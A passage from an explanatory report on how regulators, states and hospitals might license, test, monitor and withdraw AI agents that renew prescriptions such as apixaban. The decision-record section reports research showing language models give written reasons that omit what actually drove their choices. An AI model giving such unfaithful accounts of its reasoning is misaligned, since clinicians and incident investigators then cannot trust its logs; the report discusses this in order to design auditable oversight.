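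The grid also avoids a flaw in some of the risk scales described earlier, which move a task to a lower tier when a doctor reviews it. On the grid, a mistaken apixaban renewal is equally serious whether or not anyone checks it, and the other axis records the amount of checking. But the grid is still a sketch. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA has not matched the regions of the grid to particular evidence, or to its three existing classes of device.

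For the evidence itself, the agency is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. A company would first run its finished product through a large set of test cases. Innolitics lists ten areas these might cover, including whether the product recognises emergencies, asks the right follow-up questions, and gives the same answer when the wording changes. An agent would also have to notice when a tool has failed and stop for human approval before an irreversible step. The company might then have to confirm the results in more realistic conditions, using one or more of five methods:

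- running the product on past patients' data
- running it silently alongside normal care
- testing it with actors playing patients
- having clinicians judge its answers to real cases
- conducting a study in which it affects patients' care

These areas cover most of the errors that researchers have found in medical language models. Penda Health's clinics used the silent method for their control group.

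The most contentious question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before an agent's release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through the FDA, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before release measures one version, frozen months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Lenz says the FDA has offered this kind of trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

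Innolitics is right that studies of AI age quickly, but monitoring detects errors only after patients have been exposed to them, and it needs far more cases than Doctronic's small pilot can supply. Relying on monitoring instead of studies makes more sense for an acne cream than for a blood thinner, because a mistake with a blood thinner can do much more harm.

Patients, providers and companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Groups representing clinicians and hospitals want the agency to make developers responsible for safety and performance (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Some lawyers doubt the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job (Law360, *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*). A formal policy may be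 months or years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later (Covington).

### Waivers and licences from the states

Some states have acted without waiting for the FDA. Utah grants temporary waivers. State law allows at most two 12-month extensions, so Doctronic's agreement cannot continue past October 2028 unless Utah changes the law. National Law Review's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* (2026) says that Texas offers a structured framework for AI pilots, and the Associated Press reports that Wyoming is waiving rules for AI.

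A licence would be more permanent. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services, and many such bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute. Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a version from August, asserts that the state is sovereign over the practice of medicine. It has separate licences for informational and autonomous AI, and risk tiers based on the patient's condition, from preventive to critical. It also states that regulations must not protect the economic interests of "human incumbents".

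If a state adopted that last provision, a company could use it to challenge almost any requirement for human review. For example, requiring a physician to examine a patient before a first prescription protects patients, but it also protects physicians' income. A medical board would have to defend its motives for such a rule as well as its evidence.

The *Clinical AI Services Act* is a similar model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts legislation for state lawmakers. It would create a new type of healthcare provider, the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider", with an advisory board, a provider identification system and payment from state funds. It would also write Doctronic's argument into law by distinguishing professional clinical services from commercial medical devices. A state can decide whom it recognises as a provider, but it cannot remove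 a product from the federal definition of a device by renaming it.

The federal government could also object to state rules that it finds too strict. An executive order from December 2025 directs federal agencies to identify state AI laws that conflict with a national policy of light regulation. States with such laws could face lawsuits or lose federal funds. JD Supra notes that the order does not repeal the states' authority over medical practice. Utah's pilot seems an unlikely target because it loosens rules, but a state that required a doctor's signature on every AI prescription might be a likelier one.

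Congress could resolve part of the conflict by passing the Healthy Technology Act, which was introduced in the House of Representatives in early 2025. Bisson and colleagues write that the bill would recognise AI systems as practitioners eligible to prescribe. Bressman, Shachar and Stern write in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025) that it would let AI prescribe without human sign-off. Congress was still considering the bill when their article appeared in November 2025.

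### Licensing an agent as a clinician

Bressman and his co-authors propose a different solution, which is to license AI in much the same way as doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They argue that the FDA's device process suits a narrow tool from a single manufacturer. A generative product may use one company's model, another company's modifications and a third company's add-ons, and nobody is clearly accountable for the whole. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* sets out how the stages would correspond:

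| Stage | Human clinician | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Degree, national examinations, supervised training | Tests of defined skills, then a supervised pilot at accredited health systems |
| Scope of practice | Permitted services, patients and degree of independence | Permitted functions, patients and degree of autonomy |
| Local permission | Hospital grants privileges and can suspend them | Hospital's AI committee grants privileges and can switch the system off |
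| Renewal | Continuing education and periodic assessment | Updated tests every year, plus reports on clinical performance |
| Discipline | Board can fine, retrain, suspend or strike off | Board can require changes, suspend the licence or revoke it, and keeps a public record |

The proposal would also reduce conflict between federal and state regulators. Ideally, a new federal board would run the system. The FDA could still assess products before release, so that developers would not have to apply to 50 states. State medical boards could handle complaints and discipline. As an agent gained autonomy, liability would move from the supervising clinician and hospital to the developer.

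In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel apply the idea to agents that decide on care without a clinician reviewing each case. They expect the shortage of doctors to create urgent demand for such agents. The FDA cited their article in its August paper.

An editorial published alongside the 2025 proposal, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, calls the proposal a "clever thought experiment". Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) think it could add flexibility, but expect that it would be difficult to define who is responsible and to find regulators with enough expertise. A licensing system would also have to handle some basic differences between software and people.

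An agent can change much faster than a doctor who has passed an examination. A developer can replace an agent's language model in an afternoon, and Google replaced the model halfway through the AMIE study. An annual test might therefore certify a version that patients use for only a few weeks. A licence would have to name a version and require a new test after every significant change.

The supplier of the underlying model can change it, so the company that holds the licence may not know about the change. The FDA has asked for ideas on how device makers could detect such changes, and Innolitics suggests repeating a standard test every night. Software is easier to license than a doctor in this respect, because it can be retested that often.

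**A good examination result is weaker evidence of competence for an agent than for a doctor.** Examiners ask a doctor a few hundred questions and assume that someone who answers them well can also handle similar cases. That assumption often fails for language models, which may, for instance, change their advice when a patient describes the same problem in different words. The questions may also have been in the agent's training data. Examiners would therefore need many secret questions, with several versions of each. This is practical because an agent can answer thousands of questions in the time a doctor takes to answer a few dozen.

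The threat of losing a licence makes doctors careful because they would lose their income and reputation. An agent has neither to lose, so the threat can affect it only through the company that runs it. A large company might treat a fine as a cost of doing business, so the board would need the power to suspend the agent. But the board might hesitate to suspend an agent that 10,000 people a month relied on for prescription renewals, because they would all need another prescriber. A licence could require the company to keep enough physicians available to take over.

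**One mistake can reach thousands of patients.** If an agent handles 10,000 renewals a month and makes a particular error in one of every 1,000, it makes 120 errors a year. Fifty doctors who each handled 200 renewals a month with the same error rate would make just as many. But all of the agent's patients are exposed to the same weakness, while the doctors would probably make different mistakes. A patient who changed doctors might therefore be safe from the first one's weakness.

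Because every copy of the agent makes the same error, one update can correct it for everyone, whereas a board would have to find and retrain the fifty doctors one at a time. But an update can also introduce a new error for everyone. If a faulty update caused errors in 2% of renewals, it would affect 200 patients in a month with 10,000 renewals, but only ten if the licence limited each new version to 500 renewals in its first month. A new version should therefore start with far fewer than 10,000 patients, as most doctors do.

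These objections are good reasons to adapt the licence, but not to reject the proposal. The scope of practice may be its most useful part, because a regulator could use it to specify both the tasks an agent may perform and the information it must have. A licence could allow an agent to renew blood thinners only when it can read the patient's hospital records, and require it to pass every other request to a clinician.

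## How hospitals and clinics govern agents in use

A licence could require an agent to read the hospital record before it renews a blood thinner, but someone at the hospital would still have to connect the agent to the record and notice if the connection failed. This work is part of clinical governance, the arrangements by which a health organisation is held accountable for the quality and safety of its care. Suppose a hospital group wants an agent to renew prescriptions for its patients, and eventually to send routine renewals to the pharmacy before any clinician has seen them.

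### From proposal to withdrawal

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American group that works with health organisations and technology companies, sets out a six-step life cycle in *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026). It starts with defining the problem and ends with wider use, when an audit informs the decision to keep, change or retire the system. The table shows one sensible way to assign the decisions for a renewal agent.

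| Step | Who decides | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Case for using it | Clinical and executive leaders | How long renewals take now, how many patients run out, and whether longer prescriptions would solve the problem |
| Hazard assessment | A clinician trained in safety, outside the project team | The supplier's known hazards, plus any that local records and staffing add |
| Limits on its tasks | Governance committee, advised by prescribers and pharmacists | How bad an unchecked error would be, and which records the agent can read |
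| Silent trial | Governance committee | The agent's decisions compared with clinicians', judged against the full record |
| Launch | Medical director | A small pilot with prior review |
| Monitoring | Responsible clinician | Sampled decisions, escalations, complaints and hospital admissions |
| Incident review | Governance team | The agent's logs and the patient's record |
| Pause or withdrawal | Responsible clinician pauses, committee withdraws | Stopping rules written before launch |

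*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a white paper based on discussions with health systems, developers and regulators, found that it is often unclear who is accountable for an individual tool. It recommends two owners for each tool, one who knows the clinical work it affects and one who knows the technology. A hospital needs its own technology owner even for a product it buys. A separate team should oversee the owners and, if possible, include none of them, because people who have spent a year introducing a tool are poorly placed to judge whether it has failed.

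The responsible clinician or a deputy must have the authority to pause the agent without calling a meeting, for example if it loses access to hospital records on a Saturday night. Unlike the physician named on each prescription in Utah, the responsible clinician answers for how the service works rather than for every renewal.

A silent trial, like the one in Penda's control group, is easy to arrange for software that only reads records. An agent that interviews patients can't be completely silent, because patients have to answer its questions. The hospital could let the agent conduct the interview, hide its decision, and have a clinician handle the renewal as usual. That clinician should not work from the agent's summary, or both may miss the same ulcer. A pharmacist with the discharge letters could then judge the cases where the two disagreed and a sample of those where they agreed.

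### What the NHS standards require

England has the most formal version of this process, based on two standards described in NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. DCB0129 requires manufacturers of health software to manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 requires organisations that use the software to assess and manage the risks of using it in their own setting.

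The manufacturer and the buyer each keep a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, the likely causes, the controls and the remaining risk. A clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management, approves a report arguing that the system is safe enough to use. The manufacturer must share its report with the buyer, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service. By contrast, ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, lets a manufacturer keep its risk file private and disclose only the risks that remain.

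The renewal agent's log might list the hazard "renews a blood thinner after a recent bleed" with the control "a clinician reviews every renewal". When prior review ends, that control is no longer in place, and the safety officer has to assess the hazard again. This is a strength of the method, but the standards prescribe a process and do not specify an acceptable error rate, when an agent may act without prior review, or how many decisions a clinician must check afterwards.

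The current versions of both standards date from 2018, and NHS England accepts that they do not adequately cover AI. Its 11 focus groups in 2025 also wanted stronger requirements for monitoring after launch. A consultation on the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management* page, and NHS England plans to publish a response before it revises them.

According to the review, health bodies also need only "have regard to" the standards, which means they must consider them but can depart from them for a good reason. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, however, tells developers that compliance is legally required. New legal powers, in force since July 2025 and February 2026, would allow future versions of the standards to bind health bodies and software suppliers outright.

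### What the American guidance asks for

The Coalition for Health AI and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025. The guidance recommends that a hospital set up formal oversight of its AI tools, keep its board informed about them, and train the staff who use them. Before buying a tool, the hospital should ask how the supplier tested it and whether the supplier will test it on a sample of local patients. Staff should check tools that drive clinical decisions more often than tools that help with paperwork.

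In 2026, CHAI published detailed playbooks and the Joint Commission began offering a voluntary certificate, as reported in Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced that it was the first health system to earn one. The Joint Commission certifies the organisation and does not assess individual products, so the certificate is not an approval of any particular agent.

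The guidance sets no conditions for letting an agent act before a clinician has approved its decision. CHAI's risk tool comes closer, with a question that rates a system as low risk if an expert always reviews its output before anyone acts on it, medium if that review is optional, and high if it never happens. The scale leaves out review after the fact, so an agent whose renewals a doctor reads the same evening gets the same rating as one that nobody ever checks. CHAI describes the tool as a first sorting that shows where an organisation should look more closely, so a high rating does not prohibit use.

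### What a decision record can show

When something goes wrong, investigators need to reconstruct what the agent did. A usable record of one renewal would hold:

- the evidence the agent retrieved, when it retrieved it, and any search that failed
- the options open to it, with their scores if the system produces them
- the action it took, and the name of anyone who approved or changed it
- the version of the model, its instructions, its tools and its escalation thresholds

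Many agents also write out their reasons, but these may not be the real ones. In a 2023 experiment, Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, yet their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. A renewal agent might write that it had considered the bleeding risk when it had actually based its decision on the drug's name and a regular refill history.

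Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, tried to avoid the problem by building Decision2Care, an agent that writes no reasons. It breaks a case into multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every option, and a separate program applies fixed rules, such as ordering a test if its probability reaches 0.5. The log records each question, the information available at the time, the probabilities and the rule.

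The researchers ran Decision2Care on the records of 546 past emergency admissions to one Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. Most of the cases came from the benchmark used in the on-premise agent study described above. Decision2Care diagnosed 86.5% of the 546 cases correctly, while a language-model agent scored between 86.1% and 91.7%, depending on which of three models it used. Decision2Care took about two seconds per case, and the agent took more than 90.

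Because a case can be rerun quickly, researchers can test the log by removing one result and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. When they removed the results of two pancreatic enzyme tests for patients with pancreatitis, accuracy fell by 54 percentage points, so the diagnoses had depended on those tests.

Decision2Care's confidence was high enough in 269 of the cases that it did not send them to a clinician, and it misdiagnosed four of them. In all four, its confidence had jumped after a single imaging report. Without that report, it diagnosed three of the four correctly. In the fourth, it had adopted a radiologist's phrase suggesting an inflamed gallbladder without ordering the enzyme tests that pointed to pancreatitis. Adding an enzyme result did not change the diagnosis, but it lowered the agent's confidence enough to send the case to a clinician.

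These are good results for the method, but no patient received care from Decision2Care, and the researchers did not test whether clinicians who have its logs catch more mistakes. Bao and colleagues call for prospective studies of both. The agent also did poorly on some dangerous conditions, correctly diagnosing only three of seven bleeds around the brain. When the researchers replaced the decisive results with false normal ones, the agent appropriately kept only 4% of cases, but it got about one in six of those wrong. That test resembles the apixaban case, in which the patient's answer about hospital stays is false rather than missing.

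After a second bleed, the hospital could use a record like this to find the cause. Staff would rerun the renewal on the same version with the discharge letter added. If the agent then escalated the case, the missing letter would explain the error, and the hospital should fix the connection. If it still renewed the drug, the model or its rules would be at fault. But if nobody had given the agent the option of checking hospital records, that option would not appear in the log.

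### Override conditions and ethical checks

Decision records document what happened. Bisson and colleagues propose six interventions to build ethical limits into the agent beforehand, but they did not test any of them.

| Intervention | What it would do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical reasoning module | Question the agent's decisions from an ethical viewpoint and keep a record of the exchange | Proposal only |
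| Human override conditions | Bring in a person when a decision is high-risk or irreversible | Proposal in this form, though Utah's agents have similar escalation rules |
| Patient preference profiles | Give the agent the patient's values, wishes and advance directives | Proposal only |
| Tools for ethics committees | Provide templates and training for reviewing an agent's decisions | Proposal only |
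| Repository of ethical scenarios | Let developers and regulators test agents on shared cases | Proposal only |
| Regulatory sandboxes | Allow supervised use with real patients for a limited time | Utah's pilots are similar, but mainly test safety |

The ethical reasoning module could be part of the agent, a separate program or an outside service. Bisson and colleagues illustrate the need for this module with a fictional 67-year-old who has advanced pancreatic cancer and wants aggressive treatment whatever the odds. The agent recommends palliative care because another round of treatment would be toxic and extend the patient's life only slightly. A module might show that the agent had put avoiding harm above the patient's wishes, but it could not establish which should come first. If the module were another language model, its written reasoning could be as unreliable as the agent's.

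Override conditions seem more useful now, because a hospital can write them down and test them on invented cases. For apixaban, the condition might require a clinician to approve any renewal within 90 days of a hospital stay. To apply that rule, the agent would need only admission dates, which hospitals can usually share more easily than full discharge letters. Under the proposal, a clinician, the patient or the patient's representative could also question or reject any decision, and the system would record who did so.

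### When the model changes

A supplier can change an agent's language model without clinicians noticing. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI therefore recommend a direct line of communication between suppliers and the staff who monitor a tool, so that staff can do an extra check when it is updated.

The FDA lets manufacturers describe some future changes in a predetermined change control plan. Yang and colleagues think these plans work for planned, limited updates but are less suited to unexpected changes in behaviour after someone revises a general-purpose model. A hospital can protect itself better by asking in its contract for notice of every update, time to test it, and the right to go back to the old version. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) includes sample contract language for AI suppliers.

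Before accepting an update, the hospital could test the new version on a fixed set of saved cases, including several like the apixaban renewal, and then run it silently alongside the old one. If an urgent safety fix can't wait that long, the hospital could install it immediately and return to prior review until it has the test results.

Local changes need the same treatment, because a reworded screening question or a new records system can alter the agent's decisions as much as a new model can. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* warns against agents that adapt themselves without oversight, because nobody can then reliably reproduce an earlier decision.

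### Incidents, near misses and withdrawal

Suppose a pharmacist notices that the woman who wants more apixaban has just started an acid-suppressing drug. The pharmacist phones her, learns about the ulcer and cancels the renewal. The renewal is then a near miss, an error that could have caused harm but did not. Joyce and colleagues point out that near misses are often more common than injuries and can expose a weakness before anyone is hurt.

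A pharmacist who catches an AI agent's mistake may well record it as an ordinary prescribing error, or not at all. Joyce and colleagues found that staff often do not know that an AI tool contributed to a problem, and patients are even less likely to know. A box on the existing incident form for recording AI involvement would help. Some health systems have an AI specialist read every safety report that might involve such a tool.

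Where hospitals and clinics should report safety problems depends on the country. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* advises medical practices to tell the manufacturer, the body that commissions the service, and the national system for learning from safety events. In the United States, the Joint Commission and CHAI recommend voluntary, confidential reports to an independent organisation, which can share the lessons without naming the hospital. They argue that this avoids a regulatory burden that might hold back useful technology.

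Confidentiality probably makes staff more candid. But voluntary reports cannot show how often an agent fails, because a hospital that reports ten incidents may just be more careful than one that reports none. For agents that act without prior review, it would be reasonable to require reports of serious harm, as Utah has done in its acne and physical therapy pilots.

Even compulsory reports can miss a slow decline in an AI system's performance. Yang and colleagues note that this may happen as patients and ways of working change, without any single event that looks like an incident. A hospital that runs its own agent can search for harm directly. Each week it could list the patients admitted with bleeding within 30 days after an agent renewed their prescription, and compare the rate of these admissions with the rate among similar patients whose prescriptions a clinician renewed. The hospital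 would still miss patients who went to a different emergency department.

If the search reveals a problem, the hospital has to pause the agent and then have prescribers available to take the requests that keep arriving. Staff also have to find everyone whose renewal the faulty version approved, which they can do only if the records show which version handled each request. The hospital should keep those records after it withdraws the agent, because an injured patient may not bring a claim for a year or more.

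### What patients are told and may refuse

The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend telling patients "when appropriate" if AI directly affects their care, and obtaining consent "where and when relevant", which leaves both decisions largely up to hospitals. A more specific California law, in force since January 2025, requires health providers to label clinical messages written by generative AI and to explain how to reach a person. Messages that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed are exempt.

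Tying disclosure to review makes sense, although a clinician who has barely read a message can also remove the label. For an agent that acts without prior review, the notice should come before the interview and say that the prescription may go out before any clinician reads the answers. This could improve safety as well as respect the patient's choice, because a patient who assumes her doctor will see the request has little reason to mention a hospital stay she thinks the doctor already knows about.

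The right to refuse an agent means little if the alternative is much worse. If a patient's tablets run out in four days and the next appointment is in three weeks, she will use the agent whatever she thinks of it. To offer a real choice, a hospital has to let patients who refuse the agent reach a clinician soon enough to avoid missing a dose, and it should track how long they wait.

### Clinics without the staff

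Most of this is designed for organisations with committees, safety officers and an IT department. According to CHAI, 72% of health systems use or are piloting AI tools, but under 30% have a formal governance framework. Community health centres also struggle with small compliance teams, high staff turnover and little bargaining power with suppliers. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide for managing AI suppliers is more than 100 pages long, so a practice with two doctors is unlikely to read or follow it.

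The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest using existing safety and quality arrangements instead of creating new ones. This is sensible but doesn't help a clinic that has hardly any such arrangements. CHAI's other suggestion, sharing services with similar organisations, is more promising. Twenty clinics that each handle 50 renewals a month could together pay for one safety officer, negotiate one contract and run one silent trial. They would also have 1,000 renewals a month to sample, enough to detect errors that no single clinic would notice.

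Pooled figures can hide a local failure, though. If one clinic's link to hospital records stops working, its 50 renewals will barely change the average for all 1,000. Each clinic still needs someone who confirms that the agent can read the clinic's records and who knows how to switch the agent off.

A clinic that cannot manage even this should not let an agent act without prior review. This rule is hard on places with too few clinicians, because they have the most to gain from an agent and the least time to check its work. They could still use one to gather the patient's history and find the discharge letter, and leave the decision about apixaban to a doctor.
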